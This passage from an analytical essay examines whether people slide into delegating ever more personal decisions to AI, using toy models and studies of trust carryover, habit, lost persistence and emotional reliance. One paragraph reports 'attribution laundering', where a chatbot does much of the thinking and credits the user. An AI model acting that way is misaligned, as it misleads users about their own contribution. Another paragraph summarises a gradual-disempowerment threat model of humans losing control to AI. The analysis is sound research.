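Dentosal's post describes both the shifting and the resistance. Dentosal says that having Claude write the post would have been "very wrong". Asking Claude for topics would feel mildly bad, but Dentosal adds that even thinking about it to write that sentence "makes it sound more reasonable". When choosing between job offers, Dentosal would ask for feedback without giving up control completely. Dentosal doesn't yet trust any AI to book flights, but does ask Claude about social situations and sometimes about how to feel about an action.

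The limit on flights exists because the systems aren't good enough, so people will probably drop it when the systems improve. The reason for the limit on writing would still apply if Claude wrote better. To predict which of their own limits will last, people could ask which ones they would keep if AI were perfect.

The second premise is too strong as stated, because the lack of a principled stopping point doesn't mean that no stopping point will hold. Many arbitrary ones hold in ordinary life. Some people never drink before six, for example, though they could as reasonably have chosen another hour. Ruth can refuse to discuss politics with an assistant without a theory of where politics ends, because most political questions are easy to recognise and she can treat the doubtful ones as political. How well such limits work has to be judged from the history of people who have tried them. A defender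 of the argument could claim instead that most people's limits move over time, which is an empirical claim and could well be true.

### Steps too small to notice

The third of Volokh's mechanisms that applies to a single person is tolerance of small changes. He retells the parable of the frog that supposedly jumps out of hot water but stays in cold water as it heats up. He suggests that people may have a similar weakness because experience has taught them that small changes rarely deserve much attention. Since their time is limited, it is reasonable for them to ignore each small change, but together these can add up to a change they would have fought if it had come all at once.

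Ruth's eight political decisions a month show how small the steps can be. If the share she delegates to an AI grows steadily from zero to 40 per cent over a year, she ends up delegating about three of the eight. The number she delegates each month rises by one roughly every four months, which she could easily miss. If someone had proposed in January that an AI should settle 40 per cent of her political choices, she would have refused at once.

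She may also misjudge how much of the thinking was hers. *Dead Cognitions* (Tuor and Claude, 2026), an essay Aaron Tuor wrote with Anthropic's model as co-author, describes one form of this called "attribution laundering", in which a chatbot does a substantial part of the intellectual work and then credits the user with the insight. Tuor and Claude argue that users gradually get worse at judging their own contribution, and that they have difficulty noticing this. If they are right, Ruth could sincerely report that she only consults the assistant when it is in fact supplying her decisions. The essay relies on argument and doesn't measure how often this happens or how large the effect is.

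But a step may look acceptable because it is acceptable. If each of Ruth's hand-overs would still seem acceptable on reflection, a critic needs to explain why all of them together would not. Sometimes the explanation is that small harms add up. Aristotle, in a passage that Volokh quotes, warned against reasoning that "if each part is little, then the whole is little", and compared small breaches of the law to small expenses that use up a fortune. Similarly, a person can skip one chance to practise a skill with almost no effect, but will lose the skill by skipping every chance. Where the harms don't build up like this, as when Ruth lets an assistant pick her phone contract each year, a long series of acceptable steps is still acceptable.

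The steps also vary in size. In Alexander's story, the advice moves from large matters to tiny ones, so by the time it is continuous, it concerns things nobody would argue about. A person who begins by asking an AI about sunscreen and ends by asking it whom to marry moves in the other direction, and the last steps are the largest and easiest to notice. The third premise is therefore weaker for major questions within a reserved domain than for minor ones, such as how to answer a friend's message.

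People can also keep track of how much they delegate. Household budgets exist because small expenses escape notice, and a monthly tally of delegated decisions would make those easier to notice too. The writer Maggie Jackson, another contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's collection, thinks people often adopt a technology without much thought in the first years after its release and become more intentional later. Other contributors expect most people to give in without much concern. Both views are forecasts by people who follow the subject.

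### Multiplying the steps

Showing that each step is likely doesn't show that the whole slide is likely. Suppose Ruth hands her money decisions over to AI, and total dependence is five steps away: AI has to spread to her health, then her friendships, then her politics, then her faith, and finally she has to lose the ability to go back. If each step has a probability of 0.8 once the earlier ones have happened, the probability of all five is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 0.33. If each has a probability of 0.95, the result is about 0.77. Most people would call both 0.8 and 0.95 "likely", but the whole slide is improbable in the first case and probable in the second.

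Multiplying the average probability of each step can also understate the danger, because people differ. Suppose half of all users take each step with a probability of 0.99 and the other half with a probability of 0.61. The average for the first step is still 0.8. But 95 per cent of the first group and 8 per cent of the second take all five steps, which is 52 per cent of all users instead of 33. This is because most of the people who have taken four steps belong to the first group, who are very likely to take the fifth. So even if a survey showed that the average user stops early, a large minority might not stop.

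A small chance of a very bad result can be reason enough to avoid the first step, but the decision depends on how much that step adds to the risk. Say that Ruth values the help with money at 10 points and would count total dependence as a loss of 100. A 33 per cent risk of dependence is an average loss of 33 points, so she should refuse if the hand-over creates all of that risk. But if she would have had a 25 per cent risk anyway, because AI would have reached her through her job or her phone, the hand-over adds only 8 percentage points. Her average loss from it is then 8 points, less than the benefit of 10, and she should accept. People who make slippery-slope arguments about AI rarely state how high the risk would be if the first step were avoided, and without that figure nobody can tell whether keeping AI out of Ruth's finances protects her faith.

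The multiplication also treats the slide as irreversible. If Ruth can stop using AI in politics after a month, her reaching the third step is little evidence of where she will be in a year. Whether she can stop depends on the fourth premise.

### Whether the way back closes

A toy model with invented numbers makes the fourth premise more precise. Suppose Ruth's decisions in some domain score 90 while she is in practice and 50 once she has been out of practice for a while. An AI scores 80. The scores are points, not percentages, so they can exceed 100. Ruth also values deciding for herself, and *c* is the number of points she would give up to do so. She delegates whenever the AI's score exceeds hers by more than *c*. She stays in practice if she decides for herself but not if she delegates.

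With *c* at 10, a practised Ruth is 10 points better than the AI, so she keeps deciding and stays in practice. If she is out of practice, the AI is 30 points better, which is more than *c*, so she delegates and stays out of practice. Two people with the same values and the same AI could therefore live differently for years because one of them let the AI decide everything during a bad winter. This effect of earlier choices on later ones is called path dependence.

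If *c* is 40, Ruth always ends up deciding for herself. Even when she is out of practice, she would rather decide than gain 30 points by delegating, and her skill returns as she does so. If the AI improves to 110 and *c* is 10, she always ends up delegating, because the AI scores 20 points more than she does even at her best.

| AI's score | Value of deciding oneself (*c*) | AI's lead over her in practice | AI's lead over her out of practice | What lasts |
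|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 | −10 | 30 | Keeping or delegating |
| 80 | 40 | −10 | 30 | Keeping only |
| 110 | 10 | 20 | 60 | Delegating only |
| 110 | 40 | 20 | 60 | Keeping or delegating |

So far the domains have been independent. Now suppose that *c* starts at 40 in a reserved domain and falls by 15 for each other domain that Ruth hands over, because deciding for herself comes to seem less important. She is in practice, so the AI, which scores 110, leads her by 20. After she hands over money, *c* is 25, which still exceeds the AI's lead, so she keeps the reserved domain. After she also hands over health, *c* is 10, and she delegates the reserved domain too, although nothing in that domain itself has changed. After the first hand-over, an observer would have been right to say that her limit was holding.

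It is harder to stop relying on AI than to start. Suppose that Ruth takes back both money and health, and *c* returns to 40. That was enough to protect the reserved domain before, but she is now out of practice and the AI's lead has grown from 20 to 60, so she goes on delegating.

This is a small example of the slippery slope, and it depends on assumptions that may be false. It assumes that the AI is better than a person in practice. At a score of 80 it isn't, and Ruth would keep the reserved domain even if *c* fell to zero. It also assumes that the AI can be better on some score. If Ruth sees no sense in which a machine could be more accurate than she is about whether to pray, improvements in AI give it no advantage over her there.

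The assumption that *c* falls is the most doubtful. Handing over money and health might make Ruth value the remaining domains more. If *c* rose by 15 with each hand-over, it would reach 70 after two, and Ruth would then take the decision back from an AI that led by 60, even if she were out of practice. The slippery-slope argument depends on people's attachment to their own judgement weakening as they use AI elsewhere, and whether it weakens or strengthens is an empirical question.

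The model also assumes that delegating always means less practice. Dentosal wonders whether Claude is like training wheels, which teach a person to ride alone, or does the work a muscle needs to stay strong, and guesses it is a bit of both. If working with an AI taught Ruth enough to keep her score at 75 instead of 50, an AI with a score of 80 would lead by only 5. With *c* at 10, she would then go back to deciding for herself without any special effort.

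Losing a skill is different from losing the ability to stop delegating. With the AI at 80 and *c* at 10, an unpractised Ruth delegates because she compares only today's results. Suppose that a year of deciding for herself would steadily raise her score from 50 back to 90. At first she would be 20 points worse off each month than if she delegated, since she would lose 30 points of quality and gain 10 from making her own decisions. After six months the two options would be equal. By the end of the year her later gains would have made up for the early losses, and from then on she would be 20 points better off every month. She should therefore go back to deciding for herself if she is looking two years ahead, though she never will if she considers only the current week.

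### Addiction as a model of reliance

In *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy modelled people who consider how today's consumption will affect them later. In their model, a good is addictive if past consumption makes consuming it now more attractive, an effect that fades when the person abstains. Under some conditions, consumption has two stable levels, one low and one high, with an unstable level between them. A temporary shock such as a divorce can push someone from the low level to the high one, where they stay after the shock has passed. Strong addictions tend to end abruptly, because cutting down gradually means passing through levels that can't last.

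Lost practice plays a similar part in the toy model to the stock of past consumption in Becker and Murphy's. In both models, a person can settle at either of two levels, and an accident can decide which. The big difference is that Becker and Murphy's consumers foresee where their choices lead and accept it, so they don't drift by the definition used here. Someone who reasoned like them about AI might knowingly surrender their judgement in every domain, and a critic would have to object to the choice itself.

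*Rational Addiction with Learning and Regret* (1995), by Athanasios Orphanides and David Zervos, describes something closer to drift. In their model, people don't know how prone they are to addiction and find out only by consuming. Some find out too late and regret having started. Many AI users may be in this position, since it is hard to know in advance how quickly their judgement will weaken without use. For them, trying AI in a part of life they had planned to keep it out of is riskier than it looks.

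Foresight can also discourage people from going back to deciding for themselves. If Ruth expects the AI to score 110 by next year, a year of practice is no longer worthwhile, because at 90 she would still be 20 points behind, and she would value deciding for herself at only 10. Expecting a better system would be enough to stop her relearning the skill, even if she didn't trust the present one more than it deserved. Cigarette addiction has no close parallel, since smokers don't expect cigarettes to get better for them every few months.

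A more recent model, from Andrew Peterson's *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (first posted in 2024), deals with AI directly, but at the level of a community. People in the model choose between traditional ways of learning and a cheaper AI-assisted process that favours common views over rare ones. When AI-generated content was 20 per cent cheaper, public beliefs in the default model ended up 2.3 times further from the truth than with no discount. People can resist this by seeking out rarer knowledge if they think it worthwhile, which resembles Ruth's willingness to give up some quality in order to decide for herself. But Peterson's learners don't lose skill by relying on AI or carry reliance from one part of life to another. The model therefore supports the idea that convenience can do cumulative harm, but it doesn't show whether giving up a limit in one part of life weakens a limit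 in another.

### When a whole society slides

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, makes a similar argument about whole societies. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, buy things and take part. As AI takes over these roles, institutions need people less and so have less reason to serve them, while companies and countries that hold back lose out to competitors. People could permanently lose their influence over their own future without any AI rebelling, even if each replacement looks sensible to whoever makes it. A critic can reply that if AI systems faithfully serve the people who use them, those people can ask for warnings about the trend and for help in reversing it. That is a good reply to the claim that nobody would notice, but it is weaker against competition, because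 a company that understands the danger may still lose its customers if it acts alone. Personal restraint gives little protection, because Ruth's vote could stop mattering even if she kept AI out of her politics for the rest of her life.

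## Short experiments on whether trust carries from one task to another

Researchers can test a small version of the slippery-slope argument's first premise in a single sitting. They have people do one task with an AI, then a different one, and measure whether the first affects how much people trust or use the AI in the second. If nothing carried over between two tasks in the same half-hour, it would be hard to believe that relying on AI for money decisions leads people to rely on it in matters of faith. If something does carry over, its size matters, because a small effect could fade long before it reached the parts of life people want to keep AI out of.

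### One assistant, three levels of accuracy

The most direct test is the experiment by Biswas and colleagues mentioned earlier. Its 240 participants, all American adults, did the grammar, travel and picture tasks in random order, with ten questions in each. For every question, they chose whether to answer it themselves or let an AI assistant answer, making 7,200 choices in all. The researchers scripted the assistant to be right 30 per cent of the time on grammar, 60 per cent on travel and 90 per cent on pictures. After each question, participants saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the assistant was to get the next one right. Each person took part in only one session.

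Suppose good advice about money raises Ruth's estimate of her assistant by 10 points. If about 30% of that rise carries over to the next subject, as it did between tasks in the experiment, her estimate would be 3 points higher when she starts asking about health than it would otherwise have been. If her experience with each subject didn't change the difference, it would shrink to 0.9 points when she turned to friendships, 0.27 for politics and less than 0.1 for faith.

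New successes could renew the effect. If every domain added its own 10 points to the trust she carried over from the last one, the total would be 13 points after the second domain and 13.9 after the third, and it would level off at about 14.3. Carryover of this size would therefore add somewhat to the trust that an assistant earns in each domain.

The figure of 3 points comes from the researchers' main statistical model. Biswas and colleagues report others that give quite different results.

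| Comparison | Difference in the next starting estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People whose last estimate was 10 points higher, main model | 3.0 points | Some people trust all AI more |
| The same, simpler model | 4.3 points | The same, with less allowance for it |
| Each person compared only with themselves | 0.4 points, not distinguishable from zero | Only two changes of task per person |
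| Assistant 10 points more accurate in the last task | 0.9 points | Each accuracy level belonged to one task |

The first two estimates of spillover are probably too high. Participants who scored one point higher on a five-point measure of general trust in automation began each task with an estimate about 8 points higher. A participant with high general trust would give high estimates at the end of one task and at the start of the next even if nothing carried over.

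Comparing each person only with themselves removes this problem but probably underestimates carryover. A participant who happened to start the second task with an unusually high estimate would tend to end it high too. If she then started the third task at her normal level, her estimate would fall between the tasks, which would hide some real carryover.

The assistant's accuracy gives a cleaner test because a participant's temperament couldn't affect it. Participants were randomly assigned to do travel planning after either the task where the assistant was right 30 per cent of the time or the one where it was right 90 per cent. That 60-point difference in accuracy changed their starting estimates for travel planning by about 5 points. Earlier accuracy made no significant difference in another model the researchers report, but that model holds people's latest estimates constant, and accuracy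 presumably affects the next task by changing those estimates. The assistant was always best at pictures and worst at grammar, so another difference between the tasks, such as how hard people found them, might explain part of the effect.

Some trust carried over between tasks, but not much, and its likely effect on behaviour was smaller still. Participants who thought the assistant more accurate delegated more often, but judging by the strength of that link, a 5-point rise in someone's estimate of its accuracy would increase the chance of delegating only from 50 per cent to about 52. Among participants with the same opinion of the assistant, those more confident in their own judgement were less likely to delegate. Ruth may therefore keep making her own political decisions even if she comes to think better of the assistant, provided she still feels sure of her own judgement.

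### How much carryover is reasonable

Participants also learned slowly within each task. Before each task, the researchers asked them how far a single right or wrong answer would move their estimate of how often the assistant was right. From the replies, the researchers calculated how far each result should have moved the estimate under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from new evidence. Participants' estimates moved about half that far. For example, if someone's estimate was 60 per cent and should have risen to about 67 after a correct answer, it would have risen to between 63 and 64.

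Because of this caution, people gain little trust from a short lucky streak, but they are also slow to lose excess trust that they bring into a new domain. Biswas and colleagues' participants saw the correct answer after every question. People get no such answer in friendships or faith, so experience may do little to correct the trust they bring.

Biswas and colleagues describe all carryover as a departure from rationality, because their benchmark assumes that a rational person starts each unrelated task afresh. This seems too strict when one system does all the tasks, because its results on one task can be evidence of how well it will do on others. Suppose half of all assistants answer 80 per cent of questions correctly on any task, and the other half answer 50 per cent correctly. Someone who knows this but not which kind she has should expect 65 per cent. If her assistant then gets nine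 out of ten tax questions right, it is very probably one of the better ones, and she should expect about 79 per cent on her next task, even if that task has nothing to do with tax.

Her reasoning would fail if assistants' abilities varied as much between tasks as they did in the experiment, where the same assistant scored 30 on one task and 90 on another. How much trust should carry over depends on how closely a system's abilities in the two domains are correlated. If an assistant gives good advice about tax, that is decent evidence that it will advise well on pensions, but poor evidence that it will advise well on grief. People seem to make some allowance for this. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which trust transferred more readily between similar tasks. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students trusted a single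 AI agent less with drafting an email than with most of the other tasks they gave it.

These results weaken one version of the slippery-slope argument, in which people form a single opinion of "AI" and apply it to everything. Ruth's trust in the assistant on money should increase her trust in it on insurance more than on prayer. But her trust could still spread from money to very different domains through a chain of similar ones.

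### Bad experiences spread too

Spillover can also reduce reliance. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, low estimates carried over as well as high ones, so people who had just watched the assistant fail at grammar expected less of it on the next task. In *One Bad Apple*, Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024) tested whether one system's failure also reduces reliance on others, using a survey-based experiment with several algorithm-assisted tasks, such as forecasting and categorizing. By Biswas and colleagues' account, one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use other, unrelated ones. Richardson and colleagues propose that a failure lowers people's confidence in what humans and AI can achieve together. Their short conference paper is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

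Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis found something similar for moral judgements in *The AI Double Standard* (2024). After people saw one AI behave harmfully, they thought worse of AI systems in general, and they generalised more strongly about AI than about humans. This result is about blame rather than reliance, but blame could affect which parts of life people keep AI out of. For example, someone who reads that a chatbot gave cruel advice to a grieving widow may decide to keep every chatbot out of her family life, even though her own has never said anything cruel.

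However, a failure doesn't make people distrust everything involved in it. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 166 people imagine they were patients while watching a technician perform an ultrasound scan. In some versions, an AI corrected the technician's mistakes. The researchers then combined the results with data from 157 people in a similar study of academic advising. In both settings, people who saw the human expert make a mistake trusted the expert less, but their trust in the AI hardly changed, so they could evidently tell who had made the mistake. The two settings involved different people, so the comparison doesn't show whether anyone carried trust from advising into medicine.

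The type of mistake also matters. Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman studied "blatant" mistakes, which even people with little expertise confidently recognise, in four experiments. People relied less on an algorithm after seeing it make such mistakes, and in the first experiment this effect was weaker when the researchers boosted participants' expertise. So someone who knows little about medicine may stop using a good assistant after one absurd answer, but keep using a worse one whose mistakes she can't see.

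If distrust spreads from one task to another mostly after blatant mistakes, it will limit people's reliance on AI less as those mistakes become rarer. Someone who sees an assistant fail once a year rather than once a week gets fewer reminders to be careful. Their trust has much more time to spread to other tasks, and the assistant's less obvious mistakes may go on unnoticed.

### From using it once to using it again

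People can also start using a tool more without trusting it more. The best-known evidence predates chatbots. UC Santa Cruz's *Study finds that the more you Google, the more likely you are* (2016) describes an experiment by the psychologists Benjamin Storm, Sean Stone and Aaron Benjamin, who gave people difficult trivia questions, such as who was king of England during the American Revolution. They told one group to answer from memory and another to look up the answers online. Everyone then got easier questions and could choose whether to search. Those who had looked up the first set of answers were more likely to search for the second.

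The effect persisted when participants had to get up from a sofa and use an old, slow iPod touch to search, so they weren't just choosing whichever method took less effort. But UC Santa Cruz notes that searching also made people's answers more accurate, so some of them may have had a good reason to keep doing it. The experiment also moved people from trivia to easier trivia, which is closer to testing whether reliance grows within one kind of task than whether it spreads to others.

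Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran the closest equivalent with AI in *The efficiency-gain illusion*. In one of their three studies, they randomly assigned 592 Americans to do two small tasks with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to do two on their own, or to fill in a personality questionnaire as a control group. Everyone then did two more easy tasks with the chatbot available but optional. People who had started with AI used it on 44.5 per cent of these tasks, compared with 27.7 per cent among those who had worked alone.

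People who had done the first two tasks alone later used AI about as often as the control group, so the difference came from early AI use increasing later use. It made no difference whether the first tasks were easy or hard. People who had started with AI were also less inclined to agree that the later tasks were faster to do alone, although those who chose AI for them took about 7 seconds longer on average.

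The 17-percentage-point gap is far larger than the 2-point change in delegation implied by Biswas and colleagues' results. Biswas and colleagues compared people who had all just used an assistant, while Yu and colleagues compared people who had used one with people who hadn't. Still, the contrast suggests that habit may spread more readily than trust. Participants who started with AI already knew how the chat box worked, which made it easier to use again, much as having cameras already made the next use cheaper for the city in Volokh's example. They may also have thought the researchers wanted them to use it. Yu and colleagues accept that inertia could explain their result.

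If reliance spreads from one task to another mainly through habit, Ruth can't keep the assistant out of parts of her life just by doubting its answers. She might ask it about a friend because she already had it open for her bank statement. In that case, a rule about when she opens the app might help her more than doubting its advice.

However, Yu and colleagues counted anyone who typed a single prompt as having used AI. Some participants only checked an answer they had already worked out, and some were just curious, so the 44.5 per cent includes people who consulted AI as well as people who delegated the task to it. This broad measure is the right one for studying whether people can keep AI out of a part of life, since consulting it can be enough to breach that limit, but it is weak evidence that people surrendered their judgement.

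### Whether people foresee their own use

People are more exposed to drift if they can't predict what they will do. In another study, Yu and colleagues let 498 people use GPT-4o on any of four tasks and compared their choices with what a separate group said they would prefer. The second group chose AI for 33 per cent of tasks, but those who did the tasks used it for 47 per cent. For easy tasks, the figures were 20 and 38 per cent. For five tasks, including adding 27 and 56, only about 2 per cent of people on average said they would want AI, yet between 21 and 54 per cent of those who did each task used it.

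Yu and colleagues conclude that people don't realise how much they use AI. Their evidence is consistent with this but doesn't establish it, because one group predicted what they would do and a different group did the tasks. The researchers also judged the two groups by different standards. Someone might say she would rather add 27 and 56 herself, then add them and ask the chatbot to confirm the total. She would have done what she said, but the researchers would count her as an AI user.

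People might use AI so often partly because they overestimate how much time it saves. In another study, one sample of 600 people predicted how long tasks would take with and without AI, and another sample of 1,001 did the tasks. People expected AI to save almost 56 seconds per task, but it saved between 7 and 8. On the easy tasks, using AI made them 10 seconds slower, largely because writing a prompt takes time, and 41 per cent of prompts were copied instructions. The error came from their predictions about working with AI, since they were fairly accurate about how long they would take alone.

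This mistake would shrink if AI systems got faster, even if people's judgement didn't improve. The more general finding is that people overrate the convenience of asking AI. This matters for partial reliance because convenience is often people's only reason for asking. If Ruth overrates it, she may let AI make small decisions she would rather have made herself, and gain almost nothing.

### When the assistant disappears

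The fourth premise of the slippery-slope argument is that the ability to stop declines along the way. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, looked for the start of this decline in three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. Participants worked on fractions or reading questions in sessions of about 13 to 15 minutes, and half or slightly more of them had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. For the fraction problems, the assistant already had the solutions, so participants could get one by typing "answer?". The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone was given three more questions to do alone. They could skip any question, and there was no penalty for wrong answers.

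| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI / without AI | Skipped, after AI / without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the opening problems, but people with the assistant could meet that threshold by copying its answers, even if they were bad at fractions. The AI group therefore probably kept more weak participants. In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone before the assistant appeared. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. A few minutes of help seems to have reliably made people somewhat worse at the next few questions,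 but the evidence that it made them give up is less consistent.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61 per cent said they had mainly used it to get answers, and they solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76 per cent, almost the same as people who never had the assistant. This looks like the difference between delegation and consultation, and supports Dentosal's guess that an AI can work either as training wheels or as a substitute for exercise. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and people who ask for answers may also be those who care least about the task. A difference in skill is a less likely explanation, because the groups scored about the same on the pretest.

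The participants without AI had just spent ten minutes solving similar problems and seeing corrections. Those with AI had missed most of that practice, so it would be too strong to say that they lost a skill. Liu and colleagues suggest two further causes. Quick answers may change people's sense of how long a task should take, so that ordinary effort starts to feel excessive. And people who never struggle with a problem alone don't find out what they can do. The first cause would reinforce itself, since each use of AI would make the next unaided attempt less appealing. It is a possible mechanism for the fourth premise, but the experiments measured only its supposed results.

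The experiments by Liu and colleagues don't show whether relying on AI in one domain weakens judgement in another. The researchers tested people on fractions after help with fractions, and on reading after help with reading. To detect an effect across domains, they would have had to help people with fractions, for example, and then test their reading.

### Limits that nobody was defending

None of the participants in these experiments had a domain they were keeping AI out of. The researchers chose the tasks, and few people would object to using AI for some of them, such as finding the spelling mistake in "borwn fox". In the task closest to a moral decision, from Yu and colleagues, people had to say whether they would pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley, saving five people and harming no one, and justify their answer in three sentences. Almost nobody in the prediction group wanted AI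 for this task, but at least a fifth of the people who did it used AI.

That is a little worrying for anyone who expects people to decide moral questions without AI. But the easy version of the trolley problem has an obvious answer, so participants may have wanted help with the three sentences more than with the decision. They also had no stake in the outcome and had not resolved to decide for themselves, so the experiments don't measure how much resolving to do so would help.

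The low stakes could make people seem more or less willing to rely on AI than they would be in important decisions. Biswas and colleagues paid a bonus of up to £3 for good performance, and Liu and colleagues paid people the same whatever they answered, so participants had little reason to resist an easy option. A hard choice about a parent can bring weeks of guilt and lost sleep, so an assistant that offered to settle it would promise much more relief than one that adds two numbers. People might guard such a choice more closely than a laboratory task, or be more tempted to hand it over.

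All of these experiments also measured the effect within minutes, when the chat box was still on the screen or had only just gone. The 17-point gap that Yu and colleagues found could vanish overnight, or it could be the start of a habit that takes months to form. Only studies that follow the same people over time, such as a 28-day trial of ChatGPT, can show which is true.

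## Trials that follow people for weeks

In the 28-day trial, 981 adults in the United States talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran it with GPT-4o and paid people $100 for completing it. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report the results for loneliness and dependence in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. Participants also said on the first and last days whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) compare those answers in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. The answers bear directly on whether reliance spreads, because the researchers randomly assigned what each person would discuss with ChatGPT.

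### A month on assigned topics

One group received a personal prompt every day, such as a request for help reflecting on what they were most grateful for. A second group received non-personal prompts, such as planning three days in Paris or explaining inflation to a child. A third group could talk about anything. When asked whom they would choose for personal issues, people could tick a chatbot, a human online, a human in person or no preference. They could tick more than one, so someone who would talk to both ChatGPT and her sister counts as choosing both AI and a human.

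| Group | Chose AI, day 1 | Chose AI, day 28 | Chose a human, day 1 | Chose a human, day 28 | Share of conversations classed as emotional support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% | 43.1% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% | 9.6% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% | Close to none |

The share choosing AI rose by 11.6 percentage points in the personal group and 9.5 in the open-ended group, and fell by 1.2 in the non-personal group. The share choosing a human fell by 10.3, 5.4 and 1.5 points, respectively.

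Shi and colleagues then compared the groups, allowing for people's starting preference for AI. After a month, the odds of choosing AI were 3.03 times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group (95 per cent confidence interval 2.09 to 4.38), and 2.25 times as high in the open-ended group (1.55 to 3.25). So if someone had a 20 per cent chance of choosing AI after non-personal topics, a similar person would have had about a 43 per cent chance after personal topics and 36 per cent after open-ended ones. The odds of choosing a human were 0.56 times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group (0.38 to 0.83). The fall in choosing a human didn't differ significantly between the open-ended and non-personal groups.

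These are stated preferences, and nobody checked whom the participants turned to when something went wrong. They still matter to whether people can limit AI to some parts of their lives. Someone who would now consider a chatbot for personal issues is no longer keeping AI out of that part of her life, even if she would also talk to her sister.

The survey also asked about six other situations, including casual conversation, help with a task and talking about plans for the future. Shi and colleagues report only the results for personal issues in the main text, because they consider that situation most relevant, and put the other six in a supplement. Those answers matter too, since a month of personal conversations might have made people keener to plan their future with AI. Picking one question out of seven also makes a striking result more likely to arise by chance, but the gap between the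 personal and non-personal groups is large enough to remain statistically significant after a correction for seven tests.

### Who was left at the end

Of the 2,539 people who enrolled in the trial, 1,911 completed the first survey and 981 entered the analysis. The researchers removed 644 people for missing daily tasks, 535 for missing the first or last survey, and smaller numbers for other reasons.

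This may explain why the groups in the table already differed on day 1, before the conversations could have had any effect. That day, 31.6 per cent of the personal group chose AI for personal issues, compared with 20.2 per cent of the non-personal group. If the three groups were about the same size, random assignment alone would produce a difference this large in fewer than one in 200 trials. One possibility is that people who disliked discussing their lives with a chatbot tended to leave the personal group but had no such reason to leave the non-personal group. The personal group's results would then describe people who were willing to spend a month talking to ChatGPT about themselves.

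Adjusting for starting preferences removes part of this problem. The gap also grew from 11 points to 24, whereas a gap caused only by chance variation in the first set of answers should have shrunk. But the comparison between the open-ended and non-personal groups is more trustworthy, because they started less than 5 points apart, which could easily be chance, and people who could choose their own topics had less reason to quit.

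### Two ways to read the result

The more reassuring reading is that people can use AI for practical matters without becoming more willing to use it for personal ones. The non-personal group talked to ChatGPT every day for a month, and their preference for using it for personal issues barely changed. Some of their prompts came close to private life. They asked whether to confront a noisy neighbour, rehearsed turning down an invitation and discussed whether to support local or overseas charities. If familiarity with an assistant were enough to make people rely on it in other areas, this group's preference should have changed more.

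However, the trial could have missed a small effect. Judging by the precision of its overall result, the true change in the non-personal group could plausibly have been anything from a fall of 7 points to a rise of 4 or 5. A trial of this size could not detect a rise of one point a month, which would add up to 12 points in a year if it continued.

A less reassuring reading is that the non-personal group didn't set its own limits. The researchers emailed its members a topic every day, which in effect kept their conversations impersonal. Participants could change the subject once they had begun, and few seem to have done so to seek emotional support, but they had been given a topic and were being paid to discuss it. The open-ended group was given no topic, and its preference for AI rose almost as much as that of the group told to be personal.

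It rose that much in the open-ended group despite far fewer personal conversations. If participants averaged 28 conversations each, about three would have been for emotional support in the open-ended group, compared with twelve in the personal group. Perhaps the first few such conversations change people's minds and the rest add little. People may also be more impressed by support they sought themselves, or the software that sorted the conversations may have put some personal ones under advice or small talk. The open-ended group also talked for longer, averaging about 6 minutes a day compared with 5 in the personal group.

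In an earlier essay, *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that people often come to AI emotional support by accident. Someone asks for help with a tense email, complains about the colleague it is addressed to, and gets a sympathetic answer. She now thinks better of AI as a listener and is more likely to go back to it. They call this path dependence and compare it to a friendship at work that starts with a shared task.

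The trial supports the second part of this account, that personal conversations change later preferences, more strongly than the first. Participants had answered questions about loneliness and about whom they would confide in, which may have put personal topics in their minds. The open-ended group's 9.6 per cent is about three times the share that the essay cites for emotional support in ordinary use of ChatGPT and Claude.

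Shi and colleagues also tested 13 features of the conversations, and 12 predicted a preference for AI at the end, including how often ChatGPT validated people's feelings and how often people shared problems. These links held after adjusting for the assigned topic and the starting preference, but they don't show what caused the change. A person who was already becoming more willing to confide in AI would share more problems and receive more sympathy in return.

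The results suggest that what people discuss with AI matters more than how often they use it. Ruth therefore has reason for optimism if she can keep her conversations about money and health from turning to her friends. The trial doesn't show whether she can, because as far as anyone knows, nobody in the open-ended group was trying to keep AI out of their personal life. A group that had promised to avoid personal topics, but received no daily prompts, would have been closer to her situation.

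### Five minutes with an AI or a stranger

Shi and colleagues also ran two experiments on how a single conversation changes people's choices. The first, in September and October 2025, used GPT-4o, and the second, in March and April 2026, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Participants recalled a significant emotional experience from the past month and chose whether to talk about it with an AI or another participant. The researchers then assigned partners at random, regardless of that choice, and told participants which kind they had. The pairs exchanged messages for five minutes, and the listener, human or AI, had instructions to be supportive.

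Afterwards, participants chose between an AI and a human stranger for their next significant emotional experience. In the analysis, 70.1 per cent of the 529 people who had talked to an AI chose AI, compared with 45.5 per cent of the 415 who had talked to a human. People who had first wanted a human were also more likely to choose AI next time if they had just talked to an AI.

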